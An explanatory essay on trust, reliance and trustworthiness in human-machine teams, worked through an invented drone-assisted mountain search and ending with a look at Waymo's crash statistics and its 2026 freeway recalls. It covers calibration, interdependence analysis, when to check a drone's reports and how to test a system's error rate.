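# Trust in AI-enabled human-machine teams: when a team can reasonably be relied upon

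## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness in human-machine teams

A human-machine team is a group in which people and machines share a task and depend on each other to finish it. The machine may be a program that gives advice, or a vehicle or robot that acts in the physical world. The US Army has taken an interest in supply convoys in which soldiers ride in the lead truck and driverless trucks follow. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites an estimate by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, that such a convoy would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. The army gets that benefit only if soldiers let the trucks drive. Research on trust examines both whether soldiers should do so, which depends on how well the trucks work, and whether they will, which depends partly on what they think of the trucks.

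Gillespie (2022), in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, describes such a team as having at least one human and at least one cyber-physical system, which means computers joined to sensors, vehicles or other equipment. Exactly one human leads the team and is responsible for everything it does. The leader sees the team's state and sends it instructions through an interface. In the simplest teams, the leader assigns every task and makes every change of plan. Gillespie is concerned with teams where tasks must be reassigned faster than a person can manage, so software reassigns them. The leader then no longer chooses which part of the machine does a given task but is still responsible for the result. One of Gillespie's three questions is how people in that position come to trust the system enough to do their work.

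In an invented case, a coordinator is leading the search for a walker overdue on a mountain, with several ground parties and one drone. The drone carries a heat camera, and its software plans the drone's route and flags shapes that may be people. If cloud covers the ridge, the software can move the drone to another sector and put the ridge back on the list for the ground parties. A map shows the coordinator where the drone has been and what it has flagged. She is the team leader, and the drone and its software together are the machine. If the machine reports that a gully is empty when the walker is lying in it, it may be morning before anyone looks there again, and the coordinator will have to explain why.

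### Two definitions of trust

Much of the research starts from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust within organisations as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can watch or control the other. Gillespie applies this definition to machines unchanged. In their influential review, *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See counted 203 citations of the 1995 article by April 2003, far more than for any other work on trust. They nevertheless defined trust in automation differently, as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine.

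Both definitions require that something is at stake, but they place trust at different stages between belief and behaviour. Lee and See borrow a scheme from Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In one definition, trust is a willingness, which is an intention. In the other, it is an attitude, which comes one step earlier. An attitude may not lead to the corresponding act if the operator is overloaded or is more confident of doing the job by hand.

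The difference matters when someone has to find out why a team works badly. Suppose the coordinator thinks highly of the drone but expects that setting it up tonight would take more time than it saves. She is unwilling to depend on it, so on the 1995 definition she seems to lack trust, and her managers might send her on a course about the drone's strengths. On Lee and See's definition, she still trusts the drone, and the problem is the set-up time. Their definition is more useful here because it separates her opinion of the drone from everything else that affects her decision to use it.

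Reliance, the last step in the chain, is a behaviour. The leader relies on the machine when she acts on its output, or lets it act, without redoing the work herself.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the machine. The usual engineering definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Packt's *Trustworthiness of an IIoT system*, a text on industrial networks, follows the institute's framework in defining trustworthiness as the "demonstrable likelihood" that a system will keep to its "designed behavior" under any conditions. The evidence for it includes safety, security, privacy, reliability and resilience, the five properties that NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) lists under trustworthiness. The definition has less official weight than its origin suggests, because a public working group wrote the framework and the series it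 appeared in does not represent NIST's own positions.

A usable claim about how a drone behaves has to name the conditions it covers, such as terrain, weather and light, because nobody can demonstrate the drone's behavior under all possible conditions. "Designed behavior" means whatever the designers aimed for, so a drone built to find people on open hillsides may do that every time and still be of little help in a forest.

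### How the three come apart

A leader can rely on a machine she distrusts. Suppose the coordinator has seen the drone miss people before and distrusts its reports. It now marks the gully as empty. It is nearly dark, and her only free party can reach the gully or the ridge but not both. She has no time to check the report, so she acts on it and sends the party to the ridge. An observer would be wrong to infer from her decision that she trusts the drone.

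She can also trust it without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. A coordinator is in that position if her excellent drone is still in its case at the road head. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information brought people's confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

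Finally, trustworthiness does not guarantee trust or reliance. A drone may have passed every test the rescue service set and still stay in the van because the coordinator spent last winter chasing an older model's false alarms. She may also completely trust a drone whose heat camera has been faulty since a hard landing.

Researchers often conflate these ideas. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust" and frequent confusion between it and appropriate reliance. One early study defined trust calibration as the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability, which leaves out the user's attitude. Readers therefore need to check whether a figure for "trust" in this literature came from a questionnaire or from a count of what people did.

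### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Knowing how much a leader trusts the machine is not very useful without knowing how well that trust fits the machine. Lee and See use three terms to describe this fit.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. On a plot of trust against capability, well-calibrated trust lies along the diagonal. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust, which here means only that trust falls short of what the machine can do.

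Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. It is poor when large differences in capability correspond to small differences in trust. Suppose the drone finds people well on open ground and badly under trees, but the coordinator trusts it moderately everywhere. Her trust may be about right on average, which would make her look well calibrated. But she needlessly sends ground parties to open slopes the drone has already cleared, and believes its reports from the forest when she should not.

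Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the coordinator trusts the drone's navigation and its detection software separately, each according to its record. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes as the drone's capability changes, falling when sun-warmed rocks begin to look like bodies on the heat camera. With low temporal specificity, her trust reflects only the drone's average capability over the long run.

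A high level of trust is not a fault in itself, and people who are inclined to trust may not be the careless ones. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who scored people on a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may adjust better to what a machine can and cannot do, but say this needs more study. The result is still a reason not to assume that choosing a sceptic to lead the team solves the problem of overtrust.

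### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for good and bad reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They define use as the operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. The term doesn't imply bad intent. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused a faulty navigation system when they let it carry them off course for a day until the ship ran aground. Disuse is neglect or under-use of automation, and a common cause is repeated false alarms.

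Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a job without due regard for the people who remain, who are left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do. A rescue service would abuse its drone if it cut the coordinator's staff because the drone "does the searching", and left her to check a stream of alerts while also directing the ground parties. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An overloaded coordinator might accept every alert without checking it or start ignoring them all.

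Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and distrust tends to produce disuse, but trust is only one of the things that drive reliance. The coordinator who distrusted the drone but acted on its report anyway was misusing it if the drone was not trustworthy. A second ground party would have helped her, but training in scepticism would not have, because she already distrusted the drone.

### Warranted trust

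Trust can also be at the right level for the wrong reason. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) address this in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* by asking what causes the trust. They use the term "contract" for a stated behaviour that the user expects from the machine, such as flagging a person lying in the open. A machine is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the machine to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the machine's trustworthiness causes it.

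They define "causes" in terms of an intervention. Trust is warranted if changing the machine's capability could change the person's trust, and unwarranted otherwise. Their example is a user who trusts a program because it has an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good predictions often go together, since a large budget pays for both, but the interface does not make the predictions good. If someone made the predictions worse without changing the interface, the user would trust the program just as much. They cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could make doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

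It follows that we can test trust by measuring it, secretly making the machine better or worse, and measuring it again. The size of the change shows how much of the person's trust was warranted. A rescue service could do this in a training exercise by degrading the drone's detector, but could hardly do so during a real search. Jacovi and colleagues admit that methods for telling warranted from unwarranted trust are underdeveloped.

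They treat warranted trust as roughly the same as calibrated trust, but their own definition allows the two to differ. A coordinator might trust a good drone because its map looks professional. Her trust is unwarranted, but it matches the drone's performance, so it causes no harm at first. If a software update then weakens the detector, she will trust the drone as much as before.

Distrust, like trust, can be warranted or unwarranted. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets out the four combinations in a table, but acknowledges that this scheme leaves out much of how trust works. The scheme is useful in practice because it allows distrust to be a good outcome. Few machines keep every contract, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that warranted distrust of the contracts a machine cannot keep lets people use it despite its imperfections.

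### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers object to all talk of trusting machines. The objection goes back to Annette Baier, who in 1986 distinguished trust from reliance. We rely on a stool to hold our weight, but it does not betray us if it breaks. When we trust people, we count on their goodwill and feel betrayed if they let us down.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies the distinction to AI by breaking trust into five components. The truster is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it does not happen. AI can satisfy these three conditions. The truster may also feel betrayed by a failure, and expects the other to act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. In Ryan's view, AI does not meet these two conditions because it has no feelings and nobody can hold it responsible. AI could be trusted on a "rational"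 account, which treats trust as simply predicting performance, but Ryan replies that this account describes reliance. He also worries that speaking loosely of trusting AI encourages people to see machines as human and draws responsibility away from those who build and use them.

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) points out that these critics think neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" can apply to AI, just as a colour cannot apply to a number.

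Others reply that ability and reliability are enough for trust. Konaev and colleagues, writing about military teams, define trust as the human's confidence in the reliability of the system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish its tasks, a definition that does not require goodwill. Zanotti and colleagues think it is hard to distinguish trust from reliance on accounts of this kind, though one account they discuss, by Ferrario and co-authors, does distinguish them. Ferrario and co-authors say that a physician merely relies on a medical AI while she is still gathering evidence about how well it performs, and trusts it once she is willing to rely on it without gathering more. Zanotti and colleagues would keep the word "trust" for AI but treat trust in AI and trust between people as two separate notions with a common core.

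Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Ryan uses "reliance" for an attitude of confident dependence that assumes no goodwill, while Lee and See use it for a behaviour. The coordinator who acts on a report she disbelieves shows the behaviour without the attitude, so the attitude needs its own name, and engineers and psychologists already call it "trust". Goodwill is irrelevant to deciding whether to believe the drone about the gully, which depends partly on its record on gullies. Ryan's worry about responsibility is serious, but a team can address it by keeping a human leader who answers for what the machine does and by holding the manufacturer to its own obligations. His worry about treating machines as human depends on how people actually regard them.

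Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, tested that in an online experiment with 127 people, three quarters of them students. Each participant imagined being the marketing expert in a five-member team organising an author's book release and tour. The team's data analyst then left, and Dawn replaced them. Dawn was an AI for 59 participants and a human for the other 68. The two descriptions of Dawn's skills, awards and feedback were otherwise the same.

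On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AI as less trustworthy than the human, with averages of 3.75 and 4.02 (p = 0.011), a gap of just under half a standard deviation. They also reported less affective trust in the AI, the kind that rests on care and emotional ties, at 3.58 against 4.02 (p < 0.01). Cognitive trust, which rests on competence and reliability, was almost identical, at 4.24 for the AI and 4.28 for the human (p = 0.767). Participants' choices about how the team should work did not differ either.

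So people who knew the AI only from a short profile rated it as competent as a human but less warm. This is close to Ryan's distinction, and it suggests that people can trust an AI's performance without trusting it in the other sense. The evidence is thin, however. A sample this size could miss a real difference. The "trust behaviours" were choices such as whether a supervisor or the whole team should divide up the tasks, which have little to do with relying on Dawn's analysis. Participants never worked with Dawn and had nothing to lose if Dawn was wrong. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires a person to perceive some risk, and by that standard the experiment recorded first impressions of an AI colleague more than trust in one.

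## Deciding what the team is to be relied on for

Nobody can judge whether a coordinator and her drone are trustworthy until someone has named the task, the stakes, the fallback and the operating conditions. The operating conditions are the ground, weather, inputs and time limits for which the service has tested and approved the machine. The same drone can do well on open hillside and badly in forest. An error rate acceptable in a search for lost sheep would be far too high in a search for a person. Errors also matter less when a ground party is following and will correct them within the hour than when nobody will look again until morning.

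A reliance claim states these things in a form that tests could refute. "The drone works well in the mountains" is not a reliance claim, because no test result would clearly contradict it. The rescue service could write this instead:

> In a search for a missing person on open hillside, in dry air and in wind within the drone's limits, at most 1.25% of the drone's "sector clear" reports are wrong. If the drone cannot finish a sector, it alerts the coordinator at once, and a ground party searches the sector instead.

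Trial flights over hillsides where volunteers are hiding could refute the claim's first sentence, and a single unfinished sector with no alert would refute the second. The second sentence is about the whole team, so the claim fails if every ground party is busy, however well the drone works. The claim gives the coordinator no reason to rely on a report from the forest. The 1.25% figure is illustrative and depends on how bad missing a person would be compared with making a check.

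### Working out who depends on whom

The service needs to know which subtasks of a search the drone can do without help. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for working this out, called interdependence analysis. The method was meant for people designing robots, but it also suits someone judging a finished team.

The method starts from capacity: the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a team member needs to do an activity competently alone. A member who lacks some of these depends on others. Interdependence is the set of relationships that members use to manage these dependencies. It is "hard" if the job is impossible without help and "soft" if help only makes the work faster or more reliable. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft interdependence.

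The analyst first breaks the task into subtasks and lists the capacities each needs, such as sensing, deciding or acting. She then lists the ways the team could share each subtask, naming one member as the performer and the others as supporters, then swapping the roles.

Next she gives each performer and supporter a colour. A green performer can do the subtask alone, a yellow one can do it but not with perfect reliability, an orange one has some capacity but not enough, and a red one has none. A green supporter's help would make the work more efficient, a yellow one's would make it more reliable, an orange one's is essential, and a red one has no help to give. If the performer and supporter are both yellow, the team could therefore gain reliability by having them work together.

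Finally, the analyst works out what each member must be able to observe, predict and direct for the chosen arrangement to work. Johnson and colleagues take an example from Terry Fong's 2001 work on remotely operated vehicles. Fong's robot could steer round obstacles but could not always tell whether an obstacle was passable, and a human could help it decide. For that to work, the human has to see the obstacle, the robot has to predictably ask before it goes on, and the answer has to change what the robot does. Fong met these requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. The design should show only enough for the arrangement to work, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

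Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in simulation. Operators guided a humanoid robot through tasks such as attaching a hose to a spigot. Twenty-six teams qualified, and theirs won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. They had first tried to automate grasping the hose by replaying a recorded script of actions. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not verify its own grasp and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. They then let the operator pause, change, repeat or skip steps. In the contest's five hose runs they used 50 such scripts, and only half ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered from all eight.

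We can't tell from one win by the method's inventors whether the method or their skill was responsible, and they concede that a creative designer might have invented the same features without it. The hose scripts are better evidence, because the same team with the same robot did worse when it removed the human's chance to check.

Robot builders still use the approach. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies it to a robot opening a door, with colours marking the unreliable steps, and *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites it as a motivation for its operator interfaces. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) criticises existing studies of interdependence for relying on fixed task boundaries and often overlooking how teams change as they work. The criticism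 applies to the mountain search, where cloud can make an easy subtask impossible within minutes. The analyst can partly address it by using separate rows for "search the ridge in clear air" and "search the ridge in cloud".

### Adding willingness and outside circumstances

A team member who can do a subtask may still not do it. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, therefore ask whether each possible performer can do the subtask, whether it will, and whether external factors such as rules and surroundings allow it. The user fills in a table, answering each question with a tick or a cross for the human alone, the machine alone and the two jointly. A single cross rules that performer out. The user then chooses among the arrangements that remain feasible.

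In one worked example, a person and a kitchen robot make fries together. For safety, the robot may not hold a knife, so the person must chop the potatoes alone, however skilled the robot is. The person doesn't know how to fry and is afraid of burns, so the robot must do the frying. Willingness can also depend on the role. For example, a person might refuse to peel potatoes alone but be willing to peel them with the robot.

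Centeio Jorge and colleagues treat both machines and people as agents with intentions. For a drone, it is enough to take "will" to mean what its software selects when it has a choice. The drone may be able to search below the cloud on the ridge, but it won't if its software always sends it elsewhere when cloud appears.

The table was first tested on two pairs of researchers. It had 24 cells per subtask, which overwhelmed them, so it was cut to nine. Two firefighters and three researchers then spent twenty minutes filling in the new version for a robot looking for people in a burning building that firefighters could not enter. Four of the five said it would help with planning. The group struggled with the definitions, though, and disagreed about whether a firefighter steering the robot by remote control was supporting it or sharing the job. Two wanted answers between yes and no. One asked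 what would follow from giving a job to a human or to a machine, which the table does not show.

The trial gives some evidence that practitioners can use the table and find it worthwhile. It doesn't show whether the table leads to better teams, because nobody built a team with it and measured the result. The yes-or-no cells are a serious weakness for judging reliance, because they can't record that a drone usually, but not always, finds people. The table below combines the two methods for the mountain search and uses words instead of ticks and crosses.

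| Subtask | Drone alone | Help from people | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next sector | Able to weigh cloud and battery, but not the walker's habits. Willing. Allowed to switch sectors in cloud. | Essential: the coordinator knows the walker's plans | Coordinator sees cloud, battery level and sectors covered | Coordinator knows when the software will abandon a sector | Coordinator can reorder sectors |
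| Fly over the sector | Able. Unwilling to enter cloud. Strong wind may prevent it. | Useful: ground parties report local weather | Coordinator sees the drone's track; drone receives the weather reports | Coordinator knows when the drone will finish or turn back | Coordinator can recall the drone |
| Spot a person | Able on open ground, unreliable under trees. Willing. Sun-warmed rocks cause false flags. | Useful on open ground, essential under trees | Coordinator sees the heat image behind each flag | Coordinator knows what ground hides people from the camera | Coordinator can order another pass |
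| Check a "clear" report | Unable to do it reliably: a second flight may repeat the first mistake. | Essential: a ground party searches on foot | Ground party sees the drone's track and any gaps | Coordinator knows how long the check will take | Coordinator can send a party; the party can reopen the sector |

Under the last row, a walker in the gully has a second chance of being found. Checking a report takes people, but the coordinator has too few parties to check every report and must decide which ones are worth checking.

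### When to check a report

Centeio Jorge and colleagues left risk out of their analysis, partly because it is hard to calculate, but it can be calculated roughly for a "sector clear" report. Let p be the chance that the report is wrong and the walker is in the sector. Let d be the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss from missing a person, and c the loss from making a check, with L and c in the same unit.

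If the coordinator accepts the report, her expected loss is pL. If she checks it, she pays c whatever happens, and she still loses L when the report is wrong and the check misses the walker too. Her expected loss is then c + p(1 − d)L. Checking is the better choice when

c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to p × d × L > c.

Suppose that a check takes 5 minutes of a ground party's time and catches 80% of errors, and that the service counts a missed person as a loss of 500 minutes. Then d × L is 400 minutes, and the threshold for p is 5 ÷ 400, or 1.25%. The coordinator should check a report only if the chance that it is wrong is more than one in 80, because below that the party's time is worth more elsewhere.

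A check means giving up whatever the party would otherwise have achieved, and that loss is greater when dusk is near and only one party is free. d depends on how the check works. If an overhanging rock hid the walker from the camera, a second look at the same image will find nothing, but a party on foot may find him at once. A poor check raises the threshold without making the report any safer, so the coordinator needs a better check.

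The value of p depends on both the drone's miss rate, which is the share of people it flies over without noticing, and how likely the walker was to be in that sector before the flight. With the same miss rate, a "clear" report is more likely to be wrong for a gully on the walker's planned route than for a distant slope. The coordinator may need to check the gully but can perhaps leave the slope. An average over all kinds of ground is also misleading, because it can be below 1.25% when the figure for the forest is above it.

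### Losses that nobody can price

Many people will object to valuing a life in minutes. Setting L at 500 treats missing a person as no worse than losing a little over eight hours of search time, and the walker's family could fairly ask who decided that.

A defender of the rule can answer that every policy on checking implies a value for L. If the coordinator leaves a report unchecked when it has a 1.25% chance of being wrong and a 5-minute check would catch 80% of errors, she is acting as if L were no more than 500. Making L infinite doesn't help, because the rule would then require checking every report that had any chance of being wrong. The parties would spend the night going back over ground the drone had covered, while the walker might be lying in a sector nobody had searched. This answer shows that the coordinator can't avoid the trade-off, but it doesn't show that 500 is the right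 value or that anyone could find the right one.

A service that will not assign a value to L can set a maximum for p instead. If the chance of error is above that maximum, nobody may count the sector as searched on the drone's report alone. The service still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, but it can do so publicly and in advance rather than leave the decision to one tired coordinator at night.

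A ceiling is simple, but it ignores the time and people a check takes and what the check achieves. It requires a check when the risk is above the ceiling, even if that takes the last free party off a more promising search, and requires none when the risk is below it, even if a check would take seconds. It also limits the risk of each report but not the total risk. If every report just met a ceiling of 1.25%, about one in 80 would be wrong, so a service that relied on more reports would miss more people.

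The service can combine a ceiling with the checking rule. It sets the most risk it will accept on the drone's report alone, and the coordinator applies the checking rule to reports below that ceiling. If a report is above the ceiling and no party can check it, the sector stays on the list as unsearched. Even a completed check leaves some risk. With d at 0.8, it cuts a 1.25% chance of error to about 0.25%.

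### Trust in data, suppliers and the organisation

The chance that a report is wrong also depends on things outside the drone. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, lists five "trust points" for military uses of AI: the purpose of the system, its data, the way it processes them, its outputs and the organisation around it. Trust in the five is multiplied, so if trust in one is zero, overall trust is zero. The paper gives no scale for measuring trust, so the multiplication is more a metaphor than a formula. The metaphor works in one respect, because an excellent detector cannot make up for a map that puts the gully in the wrong place. But Balis and O'Neill ask only that overall trust be positive, and very low trust at all five points would meet that requirement.

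Data can be bad by accident or by design. Balis and O'Neill report that defence organisations label their data inconsistently or inaccurately, and they expect enemies to plant false data. A rescue service is rarely given false data deliberately, but the walker's last known position may be a friend's guess. If the guess is wrong, the drone may spend the most useful hour of its search in the wrong place.

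Suppliers matter because people who trust a system are usually trusting its provider too. Balis and O'Neill think that British military users have confidence in their current AI tools partly because they helped to develop them or know the people who did. Drawing on an interview with a retired French colonel, they also describe how parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing of their parachutes when the French Army introduced machines to do it. The army helped restore that confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random. This gave the supervisor a strong reason to run the machine well, so some of the renewed confidence was probably warranted. A rescue service can hardly expose its drone's maker to a similar risk, but it can write a contract that obliges the maker to disclose known faults and to announce software changes before installing them. Such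 terms will matter more as these systems spread and fewer users know the people who built them.

The organisation has to supply the fallback. Balis and O'Neill say that anyone deciding to use AI must consider what happens if it fails, and that armed forces should keep procedures that work without it. Worry about failure can also lead to disuse, as when NASA made little use of its early Mars rovers' ability to act on their own and had large teams of engineers manage them closely. In the mountain search, the fallback is a ground party. If the service cuts its ground parties because the drone seems to be doing well, the second sentence of the reliance claim may become false even if the drone hasn't changed. Balis and O'Neill suggest "continuing trustworthiness" for AI, similar to the continuing airworthiness that keeps aircraft fit for use. For the rescue service, that would mean reviewing the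 claim after every software update and every cut in staff.

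## Testing the machine's competence

A machine is capable of a task if it can do the task at all, and reliable if it keeps doing it in all the conditions where people will use the machine. If the search drone finds a volunteer on a hillside in its first demonstration, the rescue service knows that the drone is capable of finding people on hillsides, but not whether it finds nearly all of them or only half. The reliance claim is about reliability, because it allows at most 1.25% of "sector clear" reports to be wrong. A single success is almost no evidence that the error rate is that low.

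How much testing a machine needs depends on what people will let it do. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), a proposal from a group formed by the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, likewise judges a system's competency in light of its authority and the possible consequences of its actions. Modest evidence is enough for a drone that only suggests where to look first, but much more is needed if people will rule out sectors based on its reports.

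### Where the evidence comes from

Simulation lets the service run thousands of searches cheaply and safely, including some in storms where it would never fly for practice. But a simulated hillside contains only what its programmers put there. If they left out rocks that stay warm after sunset, the tests won't show whether the software mistakes such rocks for people.

In a staged trial, the organisers hide volunteers on a real hillside. This is the best way to measure an error rate, because the organisers know where everyone is and can mark each report right or wrong. But the volunteers are warm and healthy, while a walker who has been out all night may be much colder and so harder to see on a heat camera.

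A live trial tests the drone in real conditions, flying it during an actual search while ground parties still search every sector. The drone's results can't be checked with certainty, because a ground party can also miss someone. Evidence also builds up slowly if searches are rare.

Once people rely on the machine, its service record can grow to cover far more cases than any trial, but it tends to leave out the errors that matter most. If the machine wrongly reports an area clear and nobody checks, the error is discovered only if someone later happens to find the walker there.

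### How many reports to check

If the drone's true error rate is exactly 1.25%, the worst the service will accept, each "clear" report has a 98.75% chance of being right. The chance that n reports are all right is 0.9875ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 239. So if the service checks about 240 reports and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.25%. Dividing 3 by the highest acceptable error rate gives a quick estimate of the number of reports to check, in this case 3 ÷ 0.0125 = 240.

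The 95% means that a drone at or above the limit would pass the test less than one time in twenty, not that this drone has a 95% chance of being good. If the maker's last three models were all poor, the service has reason to be less than 95% sure that the new one is good, even after it passes.

Even a good drone will often fail such a test. A drone that is wrong 5 times in 900 is well within the limit, but it would get through 240 reports without an error only about a quarter of the time. The service can plan a longer trial that allows for errors, with about 380 reports if it allows one. It should set the length beforehand, because adding reports until the result looks good gives a bad drone several chances to pass.

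The trial also needs people for the drone to find. Reporting an empty sector as clear is always correct, so a drone that couldn't detect anyone would still pass a trial on an empty hill. The figures here assume that the trial has the same mix of occupied and empty sectors as real searches. It may be easier to hide volunteers in many sectors and measure how many the drone misses. The service can then use that miss rate and the chance that the walker was in the sector to work out how often a clear report is wrong.

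The calculation also treats each report as an independent test, but reports from one slope on one afternoon are related, because a ledge that hides a volunteer from the camera on one pass will probably hide him on the next.

### When an average hides a failure

Now suppose that the service has checked 1,000 reports and found 20 errors. Like the other figures for the drone, these are illustrative.

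| Weather | Reports checked | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 5 | 0.56% | about 1.2% |
| Fog | 100 | 15 | 15% | about 22% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | about 2.9% |

The upper bound is the highest true error rate that would still produce this few errors at least 5% of the time. If the true rate in clear weather were 1.25%, we would expect about 11 errors in 900 reports and would see five or fewer only about 3% of the time. The drone therefore passes in clear weather, but narrowly, since a sixth error would have raised the bound to about 1.3%.

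The drone fails badly in fog. It couldn't have passed with only 100 reports anyway, because even if none had contained an error, they would have shown only that the error rate was below about 3%.

The overall rate of 2% is a poor guide to the drone's error rate, in fog or out of it. The overall rate is 2% only when a tenth of the reports come from fog. If half of them do, the expected error rate for the same drone is 0.5 × 0.56% + 0.5 × 15%, or 7.8%. On these figures, even one foggy report in twenty pushes the average above 1.25%.

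The service should therefore approve the drone for clear weather and keep listing any sector it flew over in fog as unsearched. The reliance claim already covers only dry air, but someone still has to notice when the air stops being dry. That is hard for a coordinator at the road head if the fog is in one gully.

If analysts choose how to divide a machine's results after seeing its errors, they can make almost any machine look good in some part of them, since with enough groups a few will pass by luck. Separating results by fog is easier to defend, because fog is known to interfere with heat cameras and the service could have named it before the trial. If nobody did, the service should repeat the clear-weather test with new reports.

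The bound of 1.2% also assumes that the service found every error. Suppose ground parties did the checking and caught only 80% of errors, the figure used earlier for a check during a search. The upper bound would then rise to about 1.5%, and the drone would fail in clear weather too. This is a good reason to use volunteers whose positions the organisers know.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a far larger record than any rescue drone is likely to build. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It reports a 95% lower rate for crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and outside researchers can reproduce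 the analysis.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises an independent study with similar findings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The figures depend partly on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a reasonable person would have reported.

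In November 2025, Waymo began taking the public onto freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its managers expected new difficulties there. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Dmitri Dolgov, one of the company's chief executives, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Another manager said that roadworks and police activity can be different on freeways.

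According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in April and May. The company had already paused its freeway rides, and it gradually resumed them from late July after taking corrective action.

The failures continued, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes since October 1. Three happened on November 9, three days after Waymo changed its operating conditions so that its cars would meet fewer closures. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo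 then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Later that month, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) gives as reasons the entries into closed lanes and the fact that cars which had stopped for a police officer's hand signals then moved off again.

None of this contradicts the 82% figure. Waymo says the recent incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as crashes. Its comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, because the cars have driven too few miles on them. The crash figures could therefore be accurate and still provide no evidence about how the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

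Waymo's record shows that its cars, over all their driving on ordinary streets, had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large over so many miles. This is close to what a city needs to know when deciding whether to allow the service, but a worker standing behind cones on a freeway needs to know how safely the cars drive through freeway work zones.

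The reduction in crashes also varies a good deal by city and type of crash. In Waymo's own analysis, injury crashes fell by 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The independent study found that Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers in Austin, but the sample there was small, so the difference may be largely chance. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% for human drivers. Waymo's cars also had a higher share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did.

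Some conditions and outcomes are missing from Waymo's results. Its main cities get little snow, and the company does not yet report a separate rate for fatal crashes because they are so rare that even 271 million miles are too few to estimate one. As with the drone in fog, the conclusion is limited by the amount of evidence about the particular event or condition, however large the total.

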